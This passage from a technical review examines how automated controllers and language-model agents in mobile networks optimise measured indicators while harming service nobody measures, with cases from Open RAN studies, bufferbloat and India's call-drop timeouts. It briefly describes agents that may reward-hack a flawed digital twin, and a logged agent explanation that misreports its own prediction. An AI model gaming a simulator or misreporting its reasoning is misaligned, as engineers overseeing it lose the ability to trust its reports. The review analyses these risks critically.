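Correcting every conflict takes computing time and signalling, and it may block useful actions to prevent problems that would have passed by themselves. Two further studies from the Dublin group add a step called triage, in which the controller tolerates a conflict, corrects it or defers the decision.

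Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, base the decision on an estimate of what a correction is worth:

$$U = \eta L - \xi u - C .$$

*L* is the estimated loss if nobody intervenes, η the share of that loss a correction would prevent, *u* the uncertainty, ξ the penalty for uncertainty and *C* the cost of the correction. The controller tolerates the conflict if *U* is below −0.02 and corrects it if *U* is above 0.18 and the uncertainty is acceptable. Otherwise it defers, at most twice. With η at 0.88, a cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.02, the controller would correct a conflict with an estimated loss of 0.4, defer if the loss were 0.2 and tolerate the conflict if it were 0.05.

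In 30 simulated runs with four xApps, the controller deferred 67 per cent of conflicts, corrected 20 per cent and tolerated 13 per cent. The study compares this with simpler rules applied to the same estimates:

| Rule | Corrections per run | Value per correction | Value per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 0 | – | 0 |
| Triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Always correct | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
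| Correct whenever *U* is positive | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

The headline result is that triage achieves 3.9 times as much value per correction as always correcting. But skipping any correction of below-average value raises this ratio, and a controller that made only the single best correction in each run would score higher still. An operator presumably cares more about total value, which is lower under triage than under always correcting, even though *U* already subtracts the cost of each correction. The simplest selective rule, correcting whenever *U* is positive, achieves the highest total.

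All these values come from the formula, not from measured changes in service. Wadud and colleagues acknowledge this and call for measurements of throughput, latency and energy after each decision.

The companion study, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), does carry out each decision in a simulated network. An energy-saving xApp requests a decrease in a cell's transmit power while a coverage xApp requests an increase. The operator wants the weakest user's signal to stay above −95 decibel-milliwatts (dBm). The controller predicts the next signal strength by adding the two requested changes to the current reading. In earlier simulations, 95 per cent of such predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the actual value.

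Suppose the two requests cancel out. If the signal is at least −91.64 dBm, even a pessimistic prediction meets the limit, so the controller allows both requests. If the signal is below −98.36 dBm, even an optimistic prediction misses the limit, so the controller blocks or shrinks the power cut. Between these levels, it waits for up to two half-second cycles, then allows only as much of the cut as would keep the pessimistic prediction within the limit. At −92.5 dBm, that is 14 per cent of a one-decibel cut.

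| Rule | Throughput (Mbps) | Radio energy (joules) | Signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.40 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage xApp always wins | 76.80 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Triage did best on all three indicators, but the signal was still below the limit more than half the time. The paper's statistical guarantee covers only the conflicts that the controller tolerates. These were about 5 per cent of the total, and none led to a signal below the limit.

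Triage had fewer signal violations than the rule under which the coverage xApp always wins, which is surprising because that rule blocks every power cut and triage allows some. The paper attributes this to the way triage manages interventions but doesn't trace the cause further, so the result needs an independent check.

The claim of 30 per cent fewer corrections also depends on what counts as a correction. In one run with 400 conflicts, the controller corrected 280, deferred 101 and tolerated 19. When it defers a conflict, it holds back the energy saver's request and carries out the coverage xApp's, which has the same immediate effect as blocking the cut. If deferrals count as corrections, the reduction is under 5 per cent.

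### Harm that no indicator registers

Most of these systems begin with an indicator that has worsened. To label conflicts, Wadud and colleagues first looked for KPIs in violation, and if there were none, the label was "No Conflict". Neural networks could give earlier warning by learning what normal KPI readings look like, but those readings would not include a quantity that nobody records.

The formula in the cost-aware study has the same gap. The estimated loss *L* is multiplied by the measured fall in the affected KPIs, so it is zero if customers' videos stall but no KPI falls. *U* then equals minus the full cost of a correction, so the controller will usually tolerate the conflict.

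The rules can also miss conflicts that affect recorded indicators. The "implicit" label seems to apply only to changes in parameters that no xApp controls. In the load-balancing example, the energy saver does control transmit power, and nobody has linked that setting to the other xApp's indicator, so the rules would apparently report no conflict.

Direct conflicts are a partial exception, because a controller can compare the agents' commands. On Colosseum, the two xApps' block allocations barely overlapped, although throughput and queues differed far less. An operator can therefore tell, without measuring any harm, that two agents are trying to move a setting in opposite directions. This gives engineers a reason to investigate, but they still don't know which customers suffer or how badly.

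A compromise can also harm a quantity that no xApp manages, because QACM's formula has no term for it. The Dublin simulation tracked throughput, power consumption, energy efficiency and three measures of handovers and dropped calls, but not latency, so QACM could restore throughput and energy efficiency there while latency worsened.

### Agents that negotiate in words

Chergui and colleagues ran two simulated experiments in which agents built on language models negotiate with each other. Each agent can test a proposal in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, and look up earlier negotiations in a shared memory.

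In one experiment, a broadband agent and a low-latency agent negotiate how to divide 60 megahertz of spectrum. The delay limit for the slowest packets is 50 milliseconds for the broadband agent and 10 for the low-latency agent. Both agents use a small language model that runs on a local graphics card. In the baseline, each agent first bids for the least bandwidth that its digital twin predicts will meet its limit. In the alternative, each agent draws its opening bid at random from a range around the twin's estimate. This is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial figure.

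Over 200 trials, both versions met both limits. The random openings raised the median energy saving from about 12 per cent to 17.5 per cent, with a peak of 25 per cent. Broadband latency was about 10 milliseconds in the baseline and up to 25 milliseconds with random openings. The agents thus saved more energy by letting broadband latency rise closer to its limit, which carries the risk to customers described earlier.

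The saving may have come from lower opening offers rather than from randomness. In the published code, the most likely random opening for broadband is 10 per cent below the twin's basic estimate, while the fixed opening appears to be 5 per cent above it. A third version with a fixed but lower opening would have separated the two explanations.

The language model also had little to decide. Ordinary code calculated a random opening number and instructed the model to propose exactly that. A formula then set the size of each later step. The experiment shows that a small model can take part in such a negotiation, with an average response time of 0.95 seconds, but it barely tests the model's judgement.

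In the other experiment, a radio agent reduces bandwidth to save energy and an edge agent sets the speed of a nearby server to keep latency below 10 milliseconds. Both use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experimenters compared agents with no memory, agents with ordinary memory and agents with memory designed to bring up past failures. Agents with ordinary memory retrieved almost five successes for every failure, while those with the modified memory retrieved slightly more failures than successes.

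| Memory | Median energy saving |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 27.38% |
| Adjusted to include failures | 38.25% |

Median latency with the adjusted memory was 0.41 milliseconds, which the abstract describes as a fivefold reduction compared with agents without memory. The abstract also describes the energy saving as "roughly 40%" higher than that of agents without memory, but the medians show it was three times as large. The 40 per cent figure fits the comparison with agents that had ordinary memory.

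The energy figure seems to leave out the server's electricity. In the one negotiation log that Chergui and colleagues publish, 40 megahertz uses 20 watts and 30 megahertz uses 15, with the server at its maximum speed both times, so energy is exactly proportional to bandwidth. If that holds throughout, the edge agent could make up for the delay that narrower bandwidth causes by running the server at full speed, without raising the energy figure. This might help explain how latency and energy use could fall together. The figure also leaves out the electricity that the language models use.

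All the baselines are versions of the same agents. Chergui and colleagues argue that comparing language models with reinforcement learning would be a category error, because language models are general reasoners while reinforcement learning suits narrow, fast control. That is reasonable for a study of biases in language models, but an operator has to choose between the two and can compare their energy use at equal latency. Even a simple baseline would be informative, such as a program that uses the same twin to search for the lowest bandwidth that meets the limit.

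### Can an agent do without proxies?

The best argument for Chergui and colleagues' claim that language-model agents can do without proxies is that such agents can use far more information than a reward function does. *PandORA*'s agents received three measurements and could not request others. A language-model agent could read an error log, check a map of the network and query the agent that manages the servers about recent changes. If latency rises, it might work out whether the cause is a congested link or an overloaded processor. It might also recognise that an operator who asks for higher throughput does not want users at the edge of a cell cut off.

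Language-model agents could have an advantage in handling omitted indicators. If an engineer forgets to include latency in a reward function, they have to change the function and usually retrain the agent. A language-model agent could take latency readings into account immediately. It might also combine several weak clues into a fair estimate of something that nobody measures.

Such an estimate would still be a proxy. A log contains the events that a programmer chose to record, and a map shows what someone surveyed. Chergui and colleagues' design converts the agents' inputs to a standard list of KPIs. In both experiments, the agents judge proposals by predicted latency and energy. The memory in the second experiment records a negotiation as a failure if it breaks the SLA or ends without agreement, so an agreement that met the latency limit but made customers' video worse would be recorded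 as a success.

Training the agents on feedback from the network would not remove this difficulty, because feedback also has to arrive as a recorded quantity, such as the latency after a change. It can correct an agent that wrongly expected an action to reduce latency, but not a shared assumption that latency is all the customer cares about. Demirel and colleagues' system also starts from an operator's sentence and has to turn it into limits on recorded indicators.

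An agent's explanations are not a reliable check either. In the published log, the edge agent justifies a proposal by saying that the twin predicted a latency of 10.27 milliseconds, which it calls "still not ideal", but the prediction attached to that proposal is 3.91 milliseconds. An engineer reading only the explanation would think the proposal broke the 10-millisecond limit.

The digital twin creates another risk of reward hacking. In the second experiment, an agent can test up to five proposals in the twin before it replies. If the twin has errors, more attempts make it more likely that a proposal will pass by mistake. Chergui and colleagues warn of a similar problem with learned models of the network, where a planner may favour imagined futures that exploit the model's flaws.

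In the published log, the twin predicted a latency of 7.27 milliseconds, close to the result of 7.19, but that result came from another simulation. Neither experiment ran on a live network, which has faults and traffic that neither simulation includes.

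## Evidence from deployed networks

Two well-documented cases from live networks involved no learning agent. On the internet, engineers built equipment with oversized buffers, and a fixed rule in people's computers filled them. In India, the telecoms regulator found mobile operators using a timer setting that can keep a failing call connected. In both cases, the headline figures could look healthy while customers received poor service. Neither case is evidence of how often learning agents cause this problem.

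### Large buffers and slow connections

Most computers send internet data using TCP, a set of rules that makes a sender speed up until the network loses a packet and then slow down. Early networks had too little buffer memory to absorb bursts of traffic. In 1986 much of the internet suffered a congestion collapse, in which repeated copies of lost packets crowded out useful data. Engineers changed TCP in response, and the usual advice was to give each link a buffer that could hold about 100 milliseconds of traffic. Gettys and Nichols (2011) describe in *Bufferbloat* how buffers then grew far beyond this.

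Memory had become cheap and designers wanted to avoid losing packets, so they made buffers very large. But TCP relies on lost packets as a signal to slow down. With a very large buffer, that signal comes late, and the sender keeps speeding up after the link is full. The extra packets add delay without adding throughput. The sender measures round-trip time, but common versions of TCP don't slow down when it rises, so latency is an indicator their rule leaves out.

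Gettys ran into the problem at home while copying 20 gigabytes of files to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A round trip took less than 10 milliseconds on the idle connection and more than 1.2 seconds during the transfer, which made web browsing painful. Throughput held steady at 2 megabits per second, the full speed he expected from his uplink. Keeping that link busy required only 2.5 kilobytes in transit, and 25 kilobytes would have been allowed under the 100-millisecond rule, but he found about 500 kilobytes. At that speed 500 kilobytes take two seconds to send, so the queue was probably shorter for most of the transfer. The large buffer still lost packets, discarding them in bursts once it was full.

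Larger studies found the same thing. Gettys and Nichols cite a 2007 study of nearly 2,000 residential connections in Europe and North America, in which upstream queueing delays often exceeded 600 milliseconds on telephone-line broadband and generally exceeded a second on cable. In 2010, a study of 130,000 sessions with the diagnostic tool Netalyzr found severe overbuffering in every broadband technology. Netalyzr stopped each test after five seconds, so the true delays were probably longer.

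Ordinary speed tests did not detect the problem because they did not measure latency while the link was saturated. A home connection can take ten seconds to fill its buffers, and most tests ended sooner. A customer could therefore get test results showing high speed and low latency, yet find video calls unusable whenever someone else in the house uploaded photographs. Troubleshooting could also hide the delay, which disappeared almost at once whenever Gettys paused his transfer to investigate.

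A buffer of fixed size also can't suit a link whose speed varies. Many wireless drivers held 256 packets of up to 1,500 bytes each. A full queue of the largest packets takes 31 milliseconds to clear at 100 megabits per second and three seconds at 1 megabit per second, and moving a laptop a few centimetres could change the link's speed by a factor of ten or more. The queue formula given earlier applies to a link with random arrivals, but here the sender creates the queue by increasing its sending rate until packets are lost.

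The delay caused by oversized buffers also affects other people on the same link. Gettys and Nichols estimate that a link with ten times too much buffer has ten times the latency and takes a hundred times as long to react to congestion. One large upload can therefore starve a short exchange, such as loading a web page, even when the link's total throughput is high.

Researchers had a remedy long before most equipment used it. Active queue management drops or marks a few packets early, so that senders slow down before the queue gets long. An early version appeared in 1993, and internet researchers urged its adoption in 1998. But an expert had to configure it by hand, and wrong settings could make things worse, so many operators left it off. In 2011 Nichols was working with Van Jacobson, one of the designers of TCP's congestion control, on a version that would adjust itself. Their algorithm,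 CoDel, measures how long packets wait, not how many are waiting. It starts dropping packets if even the shortest recent wait stays above a target, normally 5 milliseconds.

Gettys also limited the rate of his own traffic so that the modem's buffer never filled. This cut the delay by almost two orders of magnitude but sacrificed some bandwidth. GÉANT, the European research network, lists later fixes, including a limit on queues inside Linux, buffer control for cable modems, and BBR, the sending method that Aurora competed against. BBR sets its pace from estimates of the link's speed and round-trip time, so it doesn't have to wait for packet loss.

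### Calls that stay connected

On second-generation (GSM) mobile networks, a setting called radio-link timeout (RLT) controls how long a call continues after the signal becomes unreadable. The phone keeps a counter that starts at the RLT value. The counter falls by one for each signalling message the phone can't decode and rises by two, up to the starting value, for each one it can. The call ends if the counter reaches zero. Messages arrive about twice a second, so a call with no readable messages lasts about 19 seconds at an RLT of 40 and about 31 seconds at 64, the highest setting.

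A long radio link timeout (RLT) can be useful because a call may recover when a car leaves a tunnel. But a caller who hears nothing for 15 seconds will often hang up, and the network then records a normal ending instead of a dropped call. Raising the RLT can therefore lower the drop rate without improving any call.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) commissioned drive tests in 12 cities and areas in May and June 2016, according to a ministerial answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament (*Consumer Complaints Redressal Mechanism*, 2016). In its Mumbai report, quoted by Business Standard, TRAI called the use of radio link timeout (RLT) by Aircel, Vodafone and Idea "incorrect" and asked for immediate correction. Most operators there used a setting of 40, according to NDTV. NDTV also reported that in Hyderabad, TRAI found higher RLT values on five operators' 2G networks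 than on the others. Eleven of the 14 networks tested there still missed the call-drop benchmark, so high settings evidently didn't guarantee a pass.

The Tribune reported that the minister responsible, Manoj Sinha, told the upper house on 22 July 2016 that some operators had high RLT values, which could sustain a poor call for longer and gave customers a poor experience. TRAI had asked the operators for details of their settings. The operators' industry body denied that anyone was masking dropped calls and correctly pointed out that RLT is a standard GSM parameter used worldwide, but that doesn't settle whether the Indian values were reasonable.

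A year later, members of parliament asked whether operators had wrongfully hidden dropped calls. According to the Lok Sabha's *Call Drop Issue* (2017), Sinha answered that no such cases had "come to the notice" of the government. The official statements show that some settings were high and that high settings can prolong bad calls, but not that an operator intended to deceive anyone, or how many dropped calls the settings concealed.

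Sinha also said in the answer that every operator had met the limit of 2 per cent on average dropped calls for a year. Yet 374,000 of the 630,000 people who took part in a government telephone survey reported call drops, mostly indoors. The survey shows that many customers were unhappy, but it doesn't show that the operators' figures were false. Someone who makes 100 calls, each with a 1 per cent chance of dropping, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one drop. People with a grievance were also more likely to answer the survey.

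### How the Indian measurements changed

In August 2016 TRAI opened a review with its *Consultation Paper on Review of network related Quality of Service standards* (2016). Business Standard's *Telecom regulator issues consultation paper on service quality standards* (2016) quotes a question on whether TRAI should require operators to set the RLT parameter and how to choose its value. TRAI also asked whether to judge performance by licence area, district or base station.

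The new rules came in August 2017. TRAI (2024) explains that averaging over a licence area and a month had hidden poorly performing cells, so operators met the benchmark while customers complained. The replacement limits, as reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, use percentiles. A 2 per cent limit covers the spread of drop rates across cells, and a 3 per cent limit covers their spread over time.

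Suppose a network has 100 equally busy cells, of which 85 drop 0.5 per cent of calls and 15 drop 8 per cent. The average is 1.6 per cent, which meets a 2 per cent limit. A limit at the 90th percentile reveals the problem, because the cell at that point drops 8 per cent. But if only five cells are bad, the network meets both limits, even though customers in those cells still lose 8 per cent of their calls. India's earlier rules also limited the share of cells with drop rates above 3 per cent, and both networks would have exceeded that limit.

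Percentiles don't solve the timeout problem, because a call that ends with the customer hanging up isn't counted as a drop in any cell. Business Standard reported that TRAI also set a benchmark for RLT in 2017. TRAI's limits also require good voice quality on at least 95 per cent of connections, which should discourage operators from prolonging bad calls. However, that figure is a quarterly average, so it can hide bad cells just as the old drop rate could.

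TRAI's *Draft Amendments in The Standards of Quality of Service of Access* (2026) reports that up to 22 per cent of calls had silences in some of TRAI's drive tests. TRAI says it had set no limit on silence because it expected a network to drop a call if the silence lasted too long. The drop rate therefore also served as a proxy for silent calls, but it worked only if networks ended those calls promptly. Calls can go silent for many reasons, so the 22 per cent figure is not evidence that anyone lengthened a timer.

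The draft counts every gap of at least four seconds in a call's voice packets and limits their number to 1 per cent of calls in the busy hour. If an operator reports both drops and silences, changing the timeout alone can't easily improve both, because a longer timeout turns some drops into silences and a shorter one does the reverse. But operators can face penalties for dropped calls, and the draft sets none for silence for now, so the longer timeout remains the safer choice for them. TRAI already recorded silences in some tests, and its 2026 drive test in Assam covers call silence, speech quality and dropped calls on the same journeys (TRAI, 2026).

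The draft revises several other measures that left out something customers care about:

| Existing measure | What it missed | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator publishes a coverage map for at least 99% of working cells | Areas shown as covered but with a deficient signal | Map is at least 98% accurate |
| Outages of over 4 hours across a whole district | Long outages affecting many customers but not a whole district | Also outages of over 4 hours for more than 10% of customers in a licence area |
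| One typical speed for each tariff | Differences between 4G and 5G | Separate typical speeds for 4G and 5G |
| None for congestion on 5G cells | Effect of new slices on other users | At most 1% of daily cell readings above 80% of resource blocks in use |

Operators could easily comply with the typical-speed rule because they set their own targets. They generally declared one speed based on their slowest technology, and measured speeds were as much as 10 to 20 times higher. The operators met their targets, but the speeds they declared did not give customers useful information.

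The congestion rule comes closest to the resource-sharing problems in the earlier experiments. TRAI is concerned that slices with strict requirements may take capacity from other users at busy times. It proposes to check each 5G cell in its busiest hour of the day, and to remove a cell from slicing if the operator can't relieve persistent congestion. Operators would also have to report how many resource blocks each slice uses. But resource-block use is a proxy for the service customers receive, and one reading from the busiest hour wouldn't show that an energy-saving agent had switched off a carrier too early at night.

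### What an operator reports about a live agent

Deutsche Telekom uses the RAN Guardian Agent to prepare its German mobile network for concerts, matches and other crowded events. The agent is based on a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5. One part searches public websites and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic and monitors the load during the event. A third can move network resources or change settings, and it records the results.

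The only performance figure in Deutsche Telekom's announcement is that processes that used to take about an hour now take a few minutes. The company's claim could well be true, and the time saved valuable, since a fix that arrives an hour into a two-hour concert helps few people. But the figure measures how long a task takes, not the service those people received, and an agent could diagnose congestion in three minutes and still choose a poor remedy.

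The announcement gives no before-and-after figures for throughput, latency, dropped calls or energy use. Companies leave such figures out of press material for reasons such as commercial secrecy and the difficulty of comparing events, so their absence is not a sign of harm. Deutsche Telekom says the agent uses performance and coverage data, and the company may be tracking all of these indicators internally.

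People outside the event are the most likely to get worse service from an event agent. If the agent moves capacity towards a stadium, connections in the surrounding streets may slow down while the stadium's figures improve. A useful evaluation would report results for both areas, and for similar events that staff handled without the agent. It would also separate changes the agent made by itself from those it only recommended, because engineers may have rejected its worst recommendations.

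### Conditions for trusting a live agent

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (August 2026), from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance, an industry body led by mobile operators, sets out what the alliance's members would need before they let agents control more of a network. It observes that rApps, the applications on the slower of the two Open RAN controllers, often optimise isolated metrics. It also warns that good KPIs in each part of a network don't guarantee good service from end to end. An action that helps the radio network can harm the core network or the customer's application.

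NGMN wants reliable measurements, records of what agents do, and people who can approve or stop risky actions. An agent responsible for the whole service would settle conflicts between, for example, radio performance and energy saving. NGMN also describes agents that test a change in a simulator or a controlled environment before applying it across a wider area. It adds "no KPI degradation" as a condition for operators to trust autonomous optimisation.

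Read strictly, that condition would block almost every change. An agent could not adjust a network already on the Pareto front, because improving one KPI would worsen another. Random variation would also block harmless changes. If an operator monitors 20 independent KPIs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one alarm 64 per cent of the time. A workable version would set a tolerance for each KPI and specify who may approve a larger loss.

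The condition also covers only KPIs. Had an operator with no measure of silence tried a longer radio-link timeout under this rule, the drop rate would have improved and the rule would have let the change through. Bigger buffers could have passed too, if the test recorded throughput under load and latency on an idle line. The safeguards differ a good deal in what they can detect:

| Safeguard | Omitted indicator | Unmeasured quantity |
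|---|---|---|
| Watching all recorded KPIs | Detects a fall if the figures separate cells, hours and groups of users | Misses it |
| Measuring the service on test phones or in applications | Detects a fall under the conditions tested | Detects it by turning it into a recorded indicator |
| Simulated trial | Detects a fall only if the simulator models that indicator | Misses it |
| Staged rollout with control cells | Detects a fall and helps identify the cause | Misses it unless staff add measurements for the trial |
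| Log of the agent's actions | Helps trace a known fall | Helps only after someone notices |
| Rollback | Stops a known fall | Helps only after someone notices |

Wider monitoring therefore has to come first. Monitoring an omitted indicator takes little effort, because someone only has to look at the figure. The Indian case shows that looking at an average may not be enough. An agent that saves energy by worsening service for the slowest users, as in Ericsson's simulation of delayed packets, would not change mean throughput.

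### Staged rollout and rollback

An operator that stages a rollout gives the agent a few cells, checks the results and then adds more. Without control cells, it can mistake the effects of other changes for the agent's. Suppose an agent puts carriers to sleep in 100 cells for a month, while 100 similar cells keep the old rule. The speed of the slowest 5 per cent of users falls from 3.0 to 2.3 megabits per second in the agent's cells and from 3.0 to 2.8 in the control cells. Growing traffic probably explains the 0.2 fall common to both groups, so the agent caused about 0.5 of the 0.7 fall in its cells.

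The control cells have to be far enough from the trial cells that they don't pick up users from a sleeping carrier. Otherwise performance drops in both groups and the agent's effect looks smaller than it is. The operator should also compare energy use against the control cells, since a mild month can reduce the energy used for cooling at every site. The trial should include at least one busy period before the operator expands it.

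A small trial can miss a small harm. An operator needs about 43,000 calls in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in dropped calls from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It needs more in practice, because calls in the same cell tend to fail together. A few quiet cells might take months to supply that many. The operator can shorten the wait by choosing busier cells, but then it learns less about rural ones.

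Staging does help with unmeasured quantities, because an operator that can't afford constant drive tests everywhere can still run them in 100 cells for a month. Staff could make test calls, play videos and time the responses in both groups. TRAI's drive tests found silent calls at a time when its regulations set no limit on them.

Rollback, which means restoring the earlier settings, needs a trigger, and an operator could automate one for a recorded indicator. For example, the network could restore the old sleep schedule if the slowest users lose more than 10 per cent of their speed compared with the control cells. The threshold has to allow for noise, or the network will keep switching back and forth. Other agents may also have adapted to the new settings, so reversing one agent's changes doesn't necessarily bring back the earlier performance.

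An operator can change a radio-link timeout or a sleep schedule in software, but the oversized buffers were harder to reverse because they were inside modems, routers and laptops that belonged to millions of people. The cable industry changed its standard in spring 2011 to allow smaller buffers, but existing customers still needed new firmware or, more often, a new modem.
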